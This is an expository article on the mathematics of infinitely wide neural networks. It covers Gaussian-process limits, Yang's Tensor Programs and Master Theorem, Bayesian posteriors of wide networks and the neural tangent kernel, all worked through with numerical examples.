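# Infinite-width limits of neural networks: why they hold for almost any architecture, and why the best-known ones leave out feature learning

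## Wide networks, random starting weights and kernels

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes an output, such as a score for "cat". Training changes the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Most networks compute in layers of simple units called neurons, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width. An infinite-width limit is a mathematical description of what a network's outputs and training converge to as the width grows without bound.

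Radford Neal found the first infinite-width limit in the 1990s, for networks with a single hidden layer and random weights. *Tensor Programs I* (Yang, 2019) extended his result to almost every network design then in use. To follow this work, the reader needs a small network written out in symbols, two theorems about sums, and the idea of predicting from similarity.

### A network in symbols

Take an input x, a list of d numbers. A network with one hidden layer has n hidden neurons, and neuron number i first forms a weighted sum of the inputs,

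hᵢ = uᵢ₁x₁ + uᵢ₂x₂ + … (one term for each of the d input numbers),

and then applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to the result, giving zᵢ = φ(hᵢ). A common φ replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves positive ones alone. Without some such bend the whole network would collapse into one weighted sum of its inputs, however many neurons it had. The n numbers z₁, …, zₙ are the activations, also called the hidden representation of x. A last set of weights, the readout, combines them into the output:

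f(x) = (v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₙzₙ) / √n.

The √n is a choice, and much depends on it.

In a deeper network, each further hidden layer takes the activations of the layer below, mixes them with an n × n table of weights, and applies φ again. Depth is the number of layers. The architecture is which layers there are and how they connect, apart from the values of the weights. Other architectures have their own counterparts to width. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, list the number of channels in a convolutional layer (the usual kind for images) and the size of the vector that runs from layer to layer in a transformer (the design behind current language models).

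Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs miss the desired answers, or labels. A common one is the squared difference between output and label, averaged over the examples. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction,

new weight = old weight − η × (gradient for that weight),

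and repeats. The learning rate η sets the length of the step. In practice each step uses only a few examples at a time, which makes it *stochastic* gradient descent, or SGD. Because the divisor √n stands in front of the entire output, it also stands in front of every gradient of the output, so it influences how far the weights travel as well as how large the output is.

The weights start at random. If all hidden neurons began with identical weights, they would compute the same thing, receive the same gradients and stay identical throughout training. So the computer draws each uᵢⱼ and each vᵢ independently from a distribution centered on zero. A different draw gives a different function. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, therefore concludes that the prediction of one freshly drawn network cannot be fundamental, since nothing favors that draw over any other,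 and that we should study the whole population of networks the random draw could produce.

### Sums of many random terms

The output f(x) is a sum of n random terms vᵢzᵢ. In the one-hidden-layer network, these terms are independent before training because each depends only on its own neuron's weights. Two old theorems describe such sums.

By the law of large numbers, the average of n independent draws from one distribution approaches that distribution's mean as n grows. If the draws have mean zero and finite variance, dividing their sum by √n instead of n gives a quantity that stays random however large n gets. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of this quantity approaches a Gaussian.

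Suppose each term vᵢzᵢ has mean zero and standard deviation 1. The typical size of the sum is then:

| Width n | Plain sum | Divided by √n | Divided by n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |

The output of a random network with n hidden neurons is a sum of n terms, and its typical size grows without limit as n increases. Dividing the sum by √n makes it approach a Gaussian random variable with fixed variance, while dividing by n makes it approach a constant, here zero. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, begins its account of network scaling with this comparison. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) links each divisor to one of the two main families of wide-network theory. The hidden representation barely changes during training with √n, but it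 changes substantially with n and a learning rate rescaled to match.

In the Gaussian limit, only the mean and variance of the readout weights matter. At large n, it makes little difference whether the weights come from a bell curve, a uniform distribution or a coin flip between −1 and +1, as long as their means and variances match. This is a large part of why one theorem can cover many networks.

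The table depends on the terms having mean zero. If each term has mean 0.5 instead, the plain sum is about 50 for n = 100, 5,000 for n = 10,000 and 500,000 for n = 1,000,000. The sum now grows like n, so dividing by √n no longer keeps it bounded, but dividing by n gives a steady 0.5. Training produces sums of this kind. At the start, vᵢ is unrelated to zᵢ, so the products largely cancel. A gradient step on one example then changes vᵢ in proportion to zᵢ. When the network processes that example again, the change adds terms proportional to zᵢ², which all have the same sign and so do not cancel. *Tensor Programs V* gives a rule of thumb for networks of any depth. Sums of activations weighted by the random initial weights grow like √n, as in the central limit theorem, while sums weighted by the changes from training grow like n, as in the law of large numbers. Any scaling that suits the initial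 weights therefore has to be checked again for the updates.

### Predicting from similarity

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that assigns a similarity score to every pair of inputs. It must be symmetric, and for any inputs xᵢ and any numbers cᵢ, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs must not be negative. The second condition allows a table of scores to be used as a table of covariances, because the sum is then the variance of a weighted total, and a variance cannot be negative.

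Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, use two standard kernels as examples. The dot-product kernel multiplies two inputs entry by entry and adds up the products. The radial basis function kernel, exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ζ²), equals 1 for identical inputs and decays as they move apart, over a distance set by ζ. A hidden layer also defines a kernel, which is the product of each neuron's activations for x and x′, averaged over the layer's n neurons. This average measures how similar the two inputs are as the network represents them. At random initial weights, the law of large numbers applies to the average, so in a wide network it hardly depends on which weights were drawn.

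Kernel regression turns scores into predictions. Take three inputs A, B and C, with known labels for A and B and none for C. Let every input have similarity 1 with itself, and let the other scores be

k(A, B) = 0.2, k(C, A) = 0.8, k(C, B) = 0.4.

The predictor has the form f(x) = a·k(x, A) + b·k(x, B), with a and b chosen to reproduce the known labels. Suppose A has label 1 and B has label −1. Then a + 0.2b = 1 and 0.2a + b = −1, which gives a = 1.25 and b = −1.25. The prediction for C is 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5, which is closer to A's label because C resembles A more than B.

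Solving the same equations for general labels gives

prediction for C = 0.75 × (label of A) + 0.25 × (label of B).

The coefficients 0.75 and 0.25 depend only on the similarity scores, so if the labels were changed to 10 and 2, the prediction would be 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. Kernel regression can fit any labels on A and B, but the labels never change the similarity score between A and C. If the labels tracked some property that C shared with B and not with A, the prediction for C would still give more weight to A's label until there were more examples. With n training examples there are n equations to solve instead of two, and the time the usual method takes to solve them grows with the cube of n.

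A Gaussian process gives the same prediction using probability. It is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of those values follows a bell curve. If its mean is zero everywhere, the process is determined by a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance of the values at x and x′. If we treat the scores above as covariances, the value at C has mean 0 and variance 1 before we see any labels. Among the random functions that equal 1 at A and −1 at B, the value at C is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and variance 0.3, by the conditioning formula that Helias and colleagues derive. The mean matches the answer from kernel regression, and the variance measures the uncertainty that remains after we see the two labels.

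The link to networks is that a wide network with random weights, under the √n scaling, is approximately one draw from a Gaussian process.

### Powers of n

A hidden layer of width n produces a vector with n entries, and the theory depends on how the size of those entries changes as n grows. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, measure this size by the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared entry. A vector has coordinate size Θ(n^a) if its root mean square stays between two positive constant multiples of n^a as n grows, and O(n^a) if it stays below some constant multiple of n^a. Typical entries therefore stay roughly constant in size for Θ(1), shrink like 1/√n for Θ(n^(-1/2)), and shrink like 1/n for Θ(n^(-1)).

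The size of a vector's coordinates differs from its length. A vector with n coordinates of size 1 has length √n. If the coordinates instead have size about n^(-1/2), the length stays about 1 as n grows, even though each coordinate approaches zero.

The two theorems give a rule for the dot product of two vectors with n coordinates. If the coordinates are of order 1, the dot product is of order n when the vectors are correlated and of order √n when they are independent with mean zero. If the coordinates are of order n^(-1/2), the dot product is of order 1 in the first case and n^(-1/2) in the second. Many changes that are each too small to notice can therefore add up to a noticeable one if they are correlated.

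Effects that vanish in the infinite-width limit are small but not zero at finite width. The widest transformers in the experiments of *Tensor Programs V* had width 8,192, where n^(-1/2) is about 0.011. An effect of that order would be around one percent, multiplied by a constant that the notation leaves out and that can matter.

### What the limit holds fixed

In an infinite-width limit, the width n goes to infinity while the depth, training data, input dimension d and number of training steps stay fixed. Defining the limit also requires a parametrization, which is a rule for how the initial weights, multipliers such as 1/√n, and learning rates change with n. This rule specifies which network to use at each width.

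Holding the rest fixed is restrictive, because in the limit the network has far more neurons than training examples and has taken few training steps relative to its width. Yang and Hu defend the short training time by citing evidence that, for a given computing budget, it is better to train a larger model for less time. The assumption about data is harder to reconcile with practice, since large language models train on trillions of words and word fragments. Other limits let the data grow along with the width, and they can behave differently. Helias and colleagues recover the plain Gaussian process when examples are few compared with neurons, but find that the network adapts its kernel to the labels when the two numbers grow in proportion.

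Nobody can build an infinitely wide network, but Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, justify studying such networks by analogy with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Physicists derive the law for infinitely many particles, yet it accurately describes real, finite parcels of gas without tracking individual molecules. Large neural networks have hundreds of billions of weights, too many for a theory to track one by one. If a wide network behaves nearly like an infinite one, a theory could use a few averaged quantities instead of the individual weights.

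The comparison holds only if networks approach the limit fast enough. According to *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026), the precise rate of convergence at finite width has become a central focus of the field. For the one-hidden-layer network, Halverson shows with a short calculation that the leading departure from Gaussian behavior, measured by averages of products of four outputs, shrinks like 1/n.

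Unlike a gas, which has one natural way of adding particles, a network can grow wider under many parametrizations. Simon and colleagues stress that the rate at which the initial weights shrink with width determines which of two quite different limits appears. A theorem about "infinitely wide networks" therefore always assumes a particular scaling, even when its title doesn't mention it.

Yang proved in 2019 that infinitely wide, randomly initialized networks correspond to Gaussian processes. The proof covers fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, networks with attention (the central operation of transformers), and combinations of these. The kernel of the Gaussian process depends on the architecture. Although the result holds for nearly every architecture, it concerns untrained networks, and the networks people use owe their abilities to training. This leaves open what the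 result tells us about trained models.

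## Why wide networks start out as Gaussian processes

Neal studied random networks as priors for Bayesian statistics. A prior is a probability distribution that expresses what seems plausible before any data arrive, and it is then updated with the data. For a neural network, the prior is a distribution over weights, from which it is hard to tell which functions are likely. Neal (1994) therefore studied the functions directly in the technical report *Priors for infinite networks*. If the readout weights are Gaussian, the functions form a Gaussian process in the limit of infinitely many hidden neurons. Neal also concluded that with this kind of prior, nobody needs to keep a network small to avoid overfitting.

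Neal's proof applies the central limit theorem to the sum over hidden neurons. Two years later Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, described it as an existence proof, because it does not give the covariance function needed to make predictions. Williams calculated that function for some choices of nonlinearity and weight distribution. Neal had also simulated deeper networks, but a proof for them took more than twenty years. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gave one for fully connected networks, with all the hidden layers growing wide together. Two other groups covered convolutional networks soon afterwards. Yang set out to prove one theorem for all architectures, so that each new one would not need its own paper.

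### The covariance, layer by layer

Take two inputs x and x′ and a deep, fully connected network, in which each neuron receives every activation of the layer below. Let each weight be Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ²/n. In an untrained network, this has the same effect as using weights of variance σ² and dividing each neuron's weighted sum by √n.

Now freeze the activations in hidden layer ℓ. A neuron in the next layer adds up n frozen numbers with Gaussian weights, and a weighted sum of independent Gaussians is exactly Gaussian at any width. The neuron uses the same weights for both inputs, so its two sums h and h′ are jointly Gaussian with covariance

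σ² × (1/n) × [φ(h₁)φ(h₁′) + … + φ(hₙ)φ(hₙ′)],

where the sums inside the bracket belong to the n neurons of layer ℓ. Different neurons in the new layer have different weights, so given layer ℓ they are independent of one another.

The only randomness left in this covariance comes from the weights further down. Suppose the pairs (hᵢ, hᵢ′) in layer ℓ behave like independent draws from a Gaussian with covariance Kℓ. By the law of large numbers the average then settles on an expected value, and

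Kℓ₊₁(x, x′) = σ² E[φ(a)φ(a′)], where (a, a′) is Gaussian with covariance Kℓ.

The neurons in layer ℓ+1 also behave like independent Gaussian pairs, so the same step applies to the next layer. If each neuron adds a random constant, called a bias, the right-hand side also includes the variance of that bias. The readout is one more step of the recursion, and the final kernel is called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel.

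As a numerical example of the recursion, let φ be ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and let σ² = 2 and the input weights have variance 1. For two perpendicular inputs of length 1, each neuron's two sums in the first hidden layer have variance 1 and covariance 0.

For the second layer the recursion needs two expected values. ReLU keeps a Gaussian draw half the time, so E[φ(a)²] = 1/2, and multiplying by σ² = 2 restores the variance to 1. That is the reason for choosing 2. Since a and a′ are independent, E[φ(a)φ(a′)] is the square of E[φ(a)] = 1/√(2π), which is about 0.159. Doubling it gives a covariance of 1/π, about 0.318. From the third layer on, a and a′ are correlated, but for ReLU the expected value still has a closed form. If the correlation is ρ in one layer, in the next it is

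[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / π.

| Hidden layer | Variance | Correlation between the two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.318 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.494 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.605 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.681 |

The correlation approaches 1 as layers are added, so a very deep network of this type gives nearly the same output for any two inputs of equal length. Depth also changes predictions. If x is the only training example and has label 1, kernel regression predicts 0.318 for x′ with one hidden layer, 0.494 with two and 0.605 with three. These predictions follow from the architecture, the weight variances and the angle between the inputs.

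### Where the argument breaks

A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, one item at a time. At every step it multiplies its current activations by the same matrix W, adds a term for the new item and applies φ.

In the argument above, we fixed one layer's activations and then drew new weights for the next. This fails in a recurrent network after the first multiplication, because the network reuses the same weight matrix W at every step and the fixed activations already depend on it. Once we condition on those activations, the entries of W are no longer independent Gaussians. If the activations at two steps are identical, for example, multiplying them by W gives the same result both times, so the second product adds no randomness.

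Yang could have patched the proof for recurrent networks alone. Instead he defined a small programming language, NETSOR, and proved a theorem about every program in it. The language has three types of variable. An A-variable is a matrix with independent Gaussian entries. A G-variable is a vector whose coordinates look Gaussian when n is large, and an H-variable is what a G-variable becomes after a nonlinearity. New variables arise by three rules:

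- MatMul multiplies an A-variable by an H-variable and gives a G-variable.
- LinComb adds G-variables with fixed coefficients and gives a G-variable.
- Nonlin applies a function to one or more G-variables, coordinate by coordinate, and gives an H-variable.

A recurrent network that reads three items x₁, x₂ and x₃ can be written as the following program. Its inputs are Ux₁, Ux₂ and Ux₃, where U is the input matrix, because each of these products is a random vector with n coordinates, while the items have a fixed length.

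| Line | Rule | Type |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ = Ux₁, a₂ = Ux₂, a₃ = Ux₃, readout v | input | G |
| W | input | A |
| s₁ = φ(a₁) | Nonlin | H |
| g₂ = Ws₁ | MatMul | G |
| h₂ = g₂ + a₂ | LinComb | G |
| s₂ = φ(h₂) | Nonlin | H |
| g₃ = Ws₂ | MatMul | G |
| h₃ = g₃ + a₃ | LinComb | G |
| s₃ = φ(h₃) | Nonlin | H |
| v·s₃/√n | output | number |

The rules allow the same matrix W to appear in two MatMul lines. A fully connected network is the special case in which every MatMul line has its own matrix.

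### Means and covariances by rule

Yang's method tracks the mean of a typical coordinate of each G-variable and the covariance of matching coordinates for each pair of G-variables. The values for the inputs are given. A product Ws has mean zero, and sums follow the usual rules for means and covariances. Two products Ws and Ws′ with the same matrix have covariance σ² E[s s′], where, inside the expectation, s and s′ stand for typical coordinates of the two vectors. In all remaining cases, such as products with two different matrices, the covariance is zero. Each expected value involves only variables from earlier lines, so one can compute the means and covariances by going through the program from top to bottom.

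Suppose the program above uses ReLU, σ² = 1 and three items for which a₁, a₂ and a₃ have independent coordinates of variance 1. Then g₂ has variance 0.5, because ReLU halves the second moment. Adding a₂ gives h₂ variance 1.5, so g₃ has variance 0.75 and h₃ has variance 1.75. The covariance of g₂ and g₃ is E[φ(a₁)φ(h₂)]. The rules make a₁ and h₂ uncorrelated, so this is 0.399 × 0.489, or about 0.195. With a new matrix at the third step, the covariance would be zero and the variances unchanged. In this example, reusing the weights makes g₂ and g₃ correlated but leaves the coordinates Gaussian.

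The theorem that justifies the rules is the Master Theorem. Let g¹, …, gᴹ be all the G-variables in a program. For any suitable function ψ of M numbers, as n grows,

(1/n) × [ψ(g¹₁, …, gᴹ₁) + … + ψ(g¹ₙ, …, gᴹₙ)] → E[ψ(Z¹, …, Zᴹ)],

where Z¹, …, Zᴹ are jointly Gaussian with the means and covariances from the rules. The convergence is almost sure, meaning that it happens with probability 1. In other words, any average over neurons comes out as if each neuron were an independent draw from one known Gaussian distribution.

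The conditions are mild. The entries of each matrix must be Gaussian with variance of order 1/n, and the coordinates of the input vectors must be Gaussian and independent across neurons. The nonlinearities and ψ must be "controlled", meaning that each grows more slowly than some function exp(C|x|^(2−ε) + c) with ε > 0. The Gaussian density falls off like exp(−x²/2), so this growth limit keeps every expected value finite. The functions need not be continuous. Earlier proofs needed stronger conditions; the 2018 proof for deep networks, for example, allowed only nonlinearities that grow at most linearly.

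The Gaussian process limit also requires that the readout v be independent of everything else and that the program use v only at the output. With all the hidden activations fixed, the outputs for any list of inputs are then exactly Gaussian, and their covariances are averages over neurons. By the Master Theorem, these averages converge to constants as the width grows. In the example, if the entries of v have variance 1, the output approaches a Gaussian with variance 1.75/2 = 0.875.

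### The proof idea

The proof has to handle a matrix W that the program has already used. Yang uses Gaussian conditioning to determine what remains random in W after some products with W are known.

1. Suppose the program has computed Ws₁ = g₂ and now needs Ws₂. All that earlier lines have revealed about W is its product with s₁.
2. Split s₂ into a multiple of s₁ and a remainder at right angles to it: s₂ = c·s₁ + r.
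3. The first part gives nothing new, since W(c·s₁) = c·g₂. For the remainder, W acts like a freshly drawn matrix, because the entries of a Gaussian matrix carry no information about directions at right angles to the ones already seen.
4. So Ws₂ equals c·g₂ plus a fresh Gaussian vector. The number c and the size of the fresh part depend only on averages such as s₁·s₂/n, which have already converged to constants by the same argument applied to earlier lines.

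In the example, s₁·s₁/n tends to 0.5 and s₁·s₂/n to 0.195, so c tends to 0.39. The product g₃ is therefore 0.39·g₂ plus fresh noise of variance 0.674. The first term has variance 0.076, so the total matches the 0.75 calculated from the rules. When there are more earlier products, step 2 splits the new vector along all the earlier vectors at once.

NETSOR does not include multiplication by Wᵀ, the transpose of W. If the entries of W have variance 1/n, then WᵀWs equals s on average, not zero, so the simple rule for MatMul would fail. Computing gradients requires transposes, which Yang left to later papers in the series.

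### How fast finite networks approach the limit

Yang tested the theory on a recurrent network with 1,000 neurons. He fed it the sentences "The brown fox jumps over the dog" and "The quick brown fox jumps ..." and recorded one output after each word. Over 100 random draws of the weights, the covariances among the 16 outputs varied around their predicted values by no more than a tenth of those values. A plot of the two final outputs for 100,000 random networks matched the predicted Gaussian. He also varied the width of four architectures, including a transformer, from 32 to 8,192, and the relative error of the kernel fell in proportion to one over the square root of the width.

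These were simulations, and the Master Theorem gives no rate. In July 2026 Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan proved one in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs*. They measure the gap between a finite network and its limit by the Wasserstein distance. To picture it, pair each random draw of the finite network with a draw from the limit, in whatever way brings the partners closest together on average. The distance is the average gap that remains. Their bound is

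distance ≤ c × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂ + …), with one term for each hidden width.

The bound covers all the vectors in the program jointly, each divided by the square root of its dimension. For two hidden layers of width 10,000, it is 0.02c. If one of them has width 100 instead, the bound rises to 0.11c, nearly all of it from the narrow layer. Quadrupling all the widths halves the bound. The constant c does not depend on the widths, but depends on the program, and so on the depth, the inputs and the nonlinearities.

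The theorem gives a convergence rate, which Yang's does not, but it covers fewer functions. Every nonlinearity must be Lipschitz, meaning that its slope stays within a fixed bound. ReLU meets this condition, but squaring does not. An extension covers attention under the further assumption that no Gaussian variable in the limit is an exact linear combination of the others.

The 1/√n rate for the outputs can probably be improved, since Trevisan had already proved a rate of one over the smallest hidden width for fully connected networks. The heuristic reason is that, given the hidden layers, the output is Gaussian with a variance that fluctuates by about 1/√n around its limit. The variance is slightly too large about as often as it is too small, so to first order the errors cancel in the distribution of the output, leaving an effect of order 1/n.

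### What the Gaussian limit leaves out

In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal called the limit "disappointing", because "infinite networks do not have hidden units that represent 'hidden features'" (quoted in Pleiss and Cunningham, *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, 2021). Many people regarded such features as the interesting part of neural network learning. Their absence follows from the central limit theorem. Each of the n hidden neurons contributes about 1/√n to the output, so no single neuron matters in the limit, and none can represent an aspect of the data that the output depends on.

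Wide random networks still behave like a Gaussian process after Bayesian conditioning on data, even though conditioning could favour networks whose hidden layers happen to contain useful features. *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the functions converge to a Gaussian process before conditioning, they converge to the conditioned process afterwards. The paper also tests this on a small data set by drawing random networks and keeping each with a probability that depends on how well it fits the labels. The experiment used two million networks with three hidden layers at each of four widths. At width 1,000, 8,596 networks were kept, and the mean and variance of their predictions were indistinguishable from those of the conditioned Gaussian process.

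That result concerns outputs, while *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior* (Hron, Novak and colleagues, 2022) describes the posterior of the weights, which is their distribution after conditioning on the data. As the hidden layers grow wide, the posterior for all the weights below the readout approaches the prior. In the limit, conditioning changes only the readout weights.

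This follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each setting of the weights by the probability that setting gives to the observed labels. If the weights below the readout are fixed, so are the last hidden layer's activations, and the network is a linear regression on them. Averaged over the readout weights, the labels are Gaussian, and their covariance is the table of similarities between the training inputs' activations, plus noise. The lower weights affect the probability of the labels only through this table. In a wide network, the table is nearly the same for every random draw of those weights, so the probability of the labels is too. Observing the labels therefore barely changes how probable each hidden layer is.

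A small calculation shows the preference fading. Take a network with one hidden ReLU layer, weights scaled as in the table of correlations above, and a single training input of length 1 with label 2 and noise variance 0.1. The table of similarities is now a single number k, the variance of the output given the hidden layer. It is 1 on average and varies between draws with a standard deviation of √(5/n). A label of 2 is large for an output of variance 1, so draws with a larger k explain it better. Compare a draw one standard deviation above the mean with one the same distance below:

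| Width n | k, low and high | How much more probable the high draw makes the label |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.776 and 1.224 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 0.978 and 1.022 | 5.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.998 and 1.002 | 0.5% |

At width 100 the data still select among hidden layers. At width 1,000,000 they barely do.

The theorem assumes Gaussian weights, a linear readout, Gaussian noise of positive variance and a table of similarities that converges, as the Master Theorem guarantees for standard architectures. It is a strong result because it covers all the lower weights jointly. In 2020, Hron and colleagues had shown only that any fixed, finite set of weights has a posterior that converges to its prior, and they warned that this "tells us little about behaviour of finite BNNs" (Bayesian neural networks). The warning was apt because the 2020 result also holds for the readout weights, which do respond to the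 data. Each readout weight moves by a vanishing amount, but the movements line up and together change the output. The 2022 theorem rules out such a collective shift in the lower layers. In the limit, no statistical test applied to all the lower weights at once could distinguish a network conditioned on the data from one drawn at random.

In the infinite-width limit, fitting a linear model to random features therefore gives the same predictions as full Bayesian inference over every weight, with much less computation. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *Scale Mixtures of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, recall an earlier finding that if we freeze the random hidden layers of a wide, fully connected network and train only the linear readout to convergence with squared loss, the resulting network is a draw from the conditioned Gaussian process. They extend this result to any architecture that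 a tensor program can express.

The theorem assumes that the number of training examples stays fixed as the width grows, and it is less useful when that number grows too. Hron and colleagues used their result to speed up sampling from the posterior. For a 20-layer residual network, a convolutional design with shortcuts between layers, they obtained a tenfold gain only when the width of the last hidden layer roughly matched or exceeded the number of training examples.

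Pleiss and Cunningham show that a one-hidden-layer network cannot both be exactly a Gaussian process and learn features. Given the hidden weights, the outputs are Gaussian, with the similarity table as their covariance. If the table varies from one draw of the hidden weights to the next, the outputs are a mixture of Gaussians of different spreads, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than any Gaussian. So the network is exactly a Gaussian process if and only if its similarity table does not depend on the hidden weights, and in that case the data cannot favor some hidden features over others.

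Pleiss and Cunningham illustrate the loss with deep Gaussian processes, models in which each layer is a random function drawn from a Gaussian process. Such a model can represent very complicated functions even at width 1, so any effect of width has little to do with a lack of capacity. They fitted a two-layer model to noisy data with a sudden jump. At width 1, the fitted model had low similarity between points near the jump and high similarity between points far from it, and it reproduced the jump well. As the width increased, the similarity came to depend only on the distance between two points, and the fit got worse.

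Changing the prior can make the limit non-Gaussian, but this alone does not restore feature learning. Lee and colleagues draw the variance of the readout weights at random, once for the whole network, and obtain a richer family of limits that includes Student's t processes, which have heavier tails than Gaussian ones. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) reports a related proof for networks conditioned on data. In Lee and colleagues' construction, however, the random variance multiplies every similarity score by the same number, which cancels in kernel regression without noise and leaves the predictions unchanged. Neal proposed weights with distributions so heavy-tailed that the central limit theorem no longer applies. A few very large readout weights then dominate the sum however many neurons there are, so individual neurons still contribute noticeably to the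 output.

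## Training changes the outputs while hidden representations stand still

Bayesian conditioning leaves the hidden layers of a very wide network unchanged. Most networks, though, learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in every layer. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) showed that under the √n scaling, gradient descent also reduces to prediction with a fixed kernel. This kernel differs from the NNGP kernel because it includes the effect of training the hidden layers, but the hidden representation still does not change.

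### One gradient step

Suppose a network takes a gradient step on a training example x′. Let χ be the rate at which the loss rises with the output f(x′). If the loss is half the squared error, χ is f(x′) minus the label. Write ∂f(x)/∂w for the rate at which the output at x rises with a weight w. By the chain rule, the step changes each weight by

−η χ ∂f(x′)/∂w.

Outputs at other inputs depend on the same weights, so they move too. To first order, the change at x is the sum, over all weights, of ∂f(x)/∂w times the change in w:

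change in f(x) ≈ −η χ NTK(x, x′),

where NTK(x, x′) is the sum over all weights of ∂f(x)/∂w × ∂f(x′)/∂w.

This sum is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the inner product of the network's gradients at two inputs. It measures how much training on one input changes the output at the other.

In the network with one hidden layer, the derivative of the output is zᵢ/√n for a readout weight vᵢ and vᵢsᵢxⱼ/√n for an input weight uᵢⱼ, where sᵢ is the slope of φ at hᵢ. Multiplying the derivatives for x and x′ and adding them up gives

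NTK(x, x′) = (1/n)[z₁z₁′ + … + zₙzₙ′] + (x·x′) × (1/n)[v₁²s₁s₁′ + … + vₙ²sₙsₙ′].

The first average comes from training the readout and measures how similar the two inputs are in the last hidden layer's representation. Yang and Hu call it the feature kernel. The second average comes from training the hidden layer.

For example, let φ be ReLU, let all weights have variance 1, and take two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, so that x·x′ = 0.5. The slope of ReLU is 1 for a positive sum and 0 for a negative one, and a neuron's sums for the two inputs are both positive with probability 1/3. In a wide network the two averages are therefore close to 0.304 and 0.333, and NTK(x, x′) is close to 0.304 + 0.5 × 0.333 = 0.471. For an input paired with itself, the kernel is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so a step that raises the output at x′ by 0.1 raises the output at x by about 0.047.

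### A kernel that converges and then stays fixed

The derivatives depend on the weights, so in an ordinary network the NTK is random at initialization and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the width of a fully connected network goes to infinity, the NTK at initialization converges to a kernel that does not depend on the initial weights drawn. They also proved that in this limit the kernel stays constant during training.

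Convergence at initialization is close in spirit to the Gaussian process result, and the limiting kernel has a similar recursion. Let Kℓ be the covariance of the neurons' sums in layer ℓ, as before, and let σ² again set the scale of the weights. Without biases,

NTKℓ₊₁(x, x′) = NTKℓ(x, x′) × σ² E[s(a)s(a′)] + Kℓ₊₁(x, x′),

where s is the slope of φ, the pair (a, a′) is Gaussian with covariance Kℓ, and NTK₁ = K₁. The last term is the contribution of the newest layer of weights. The product is the contribution of all the layers below, weakened or strengthened by the slopes their signal has to pass through. The kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the scale of the initial weights. For this result φ must be Lipschitz.

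The recursion shows that training all the layers gives different predictions from training the readout alone. The table again uses two perpendicular inputs of length 1, with ReLU and σ² = 2. Here x has the label 1 and x′ is unlabeled. The table gives the prediction for x′, averaged over random starting weights, once the network fits the label for x.

| Hidden layers | Training the readout only (NNGP kernel) | Training every layer (NTK) |
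|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.159 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.229 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.265 |

So the hidden layers do take part in the fit, and they change the answer substantially.

The claim about training needs more. φ must also have a bounded second derivative, which excludes ReLU, though Jacot and colleagues suspected that the smoothness was only a convenience for the proof. The proof treats training as a continuous flow over a fixed stretch of time, and it assumes that the total push from the loss stays bounded over that stretch. For squared loss this holds automatically, because the error shrinks. Under these conditions the first-order formula becomes exact in the limit at every moment of training, with the same kernel throughout. In discrete steps, if the network sees example xₜ at step t, the rule is

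fₜ₊₁(x) = fₜ(x) − η NTK(x, xₜ) χₜ.

This rule doesn't involve the weights, so the initial outputs, the kernel and the labels are enough to predict how the outputs will evolve. The network behaves like a linear model whose inputs are the derivatives ∂f(x)/∂w at initialization, with one adjustable coefficient per weight. A neural network's loss is normally a complicated function of its weights, with many places where gradient descent might stall. With a fixed kernel, training can instead be treated as descent on the squared loss as a function of the outputs, which is convex and has a single minimum.

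### The solution for squared loss

With half the summed squared error as the loss and continuous time, the rule has an exact solution. Collect the outputs on the training inputs in a vector fₜ and the labels in a vector y, and let NTK stand for the table of kernel values between training inputs. Then

fₜ − y = e^(−ηt·NTK) (f₀ − y).

The exponential of a table acts separately on each of the table's eigenvectors, which are the patterns of error that the table only rescales. A pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks by the factor e^(−ηλt).

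For the two inputs at 60 degrees, the table has 1 on the diagonal and 0.471 off it. An error that is the same on both inputs has eigenvalue 1.471, and an error that is opposite on the two has eigenvalue 0.529. The network therefore learns what similar inputs have in common faster than it learns to tell them apart. At ηt = 2, about 5% of the shared error remains, compared with 35% of the opposite error.

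On real data the gap can be far larger. Jacot and colleagues computed the three leading eigenvalues for 512 images of handwritten digits, using a network of width 10,000, and found 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first belongs to a pattern that is almost constant across images, so the network corrects its average output about 42 times as fast as the next pattern. They argued that this difference in speed supports early stopping, which means ending training before the fit is perfect, because the slow patterns tend to be the noisy ones.

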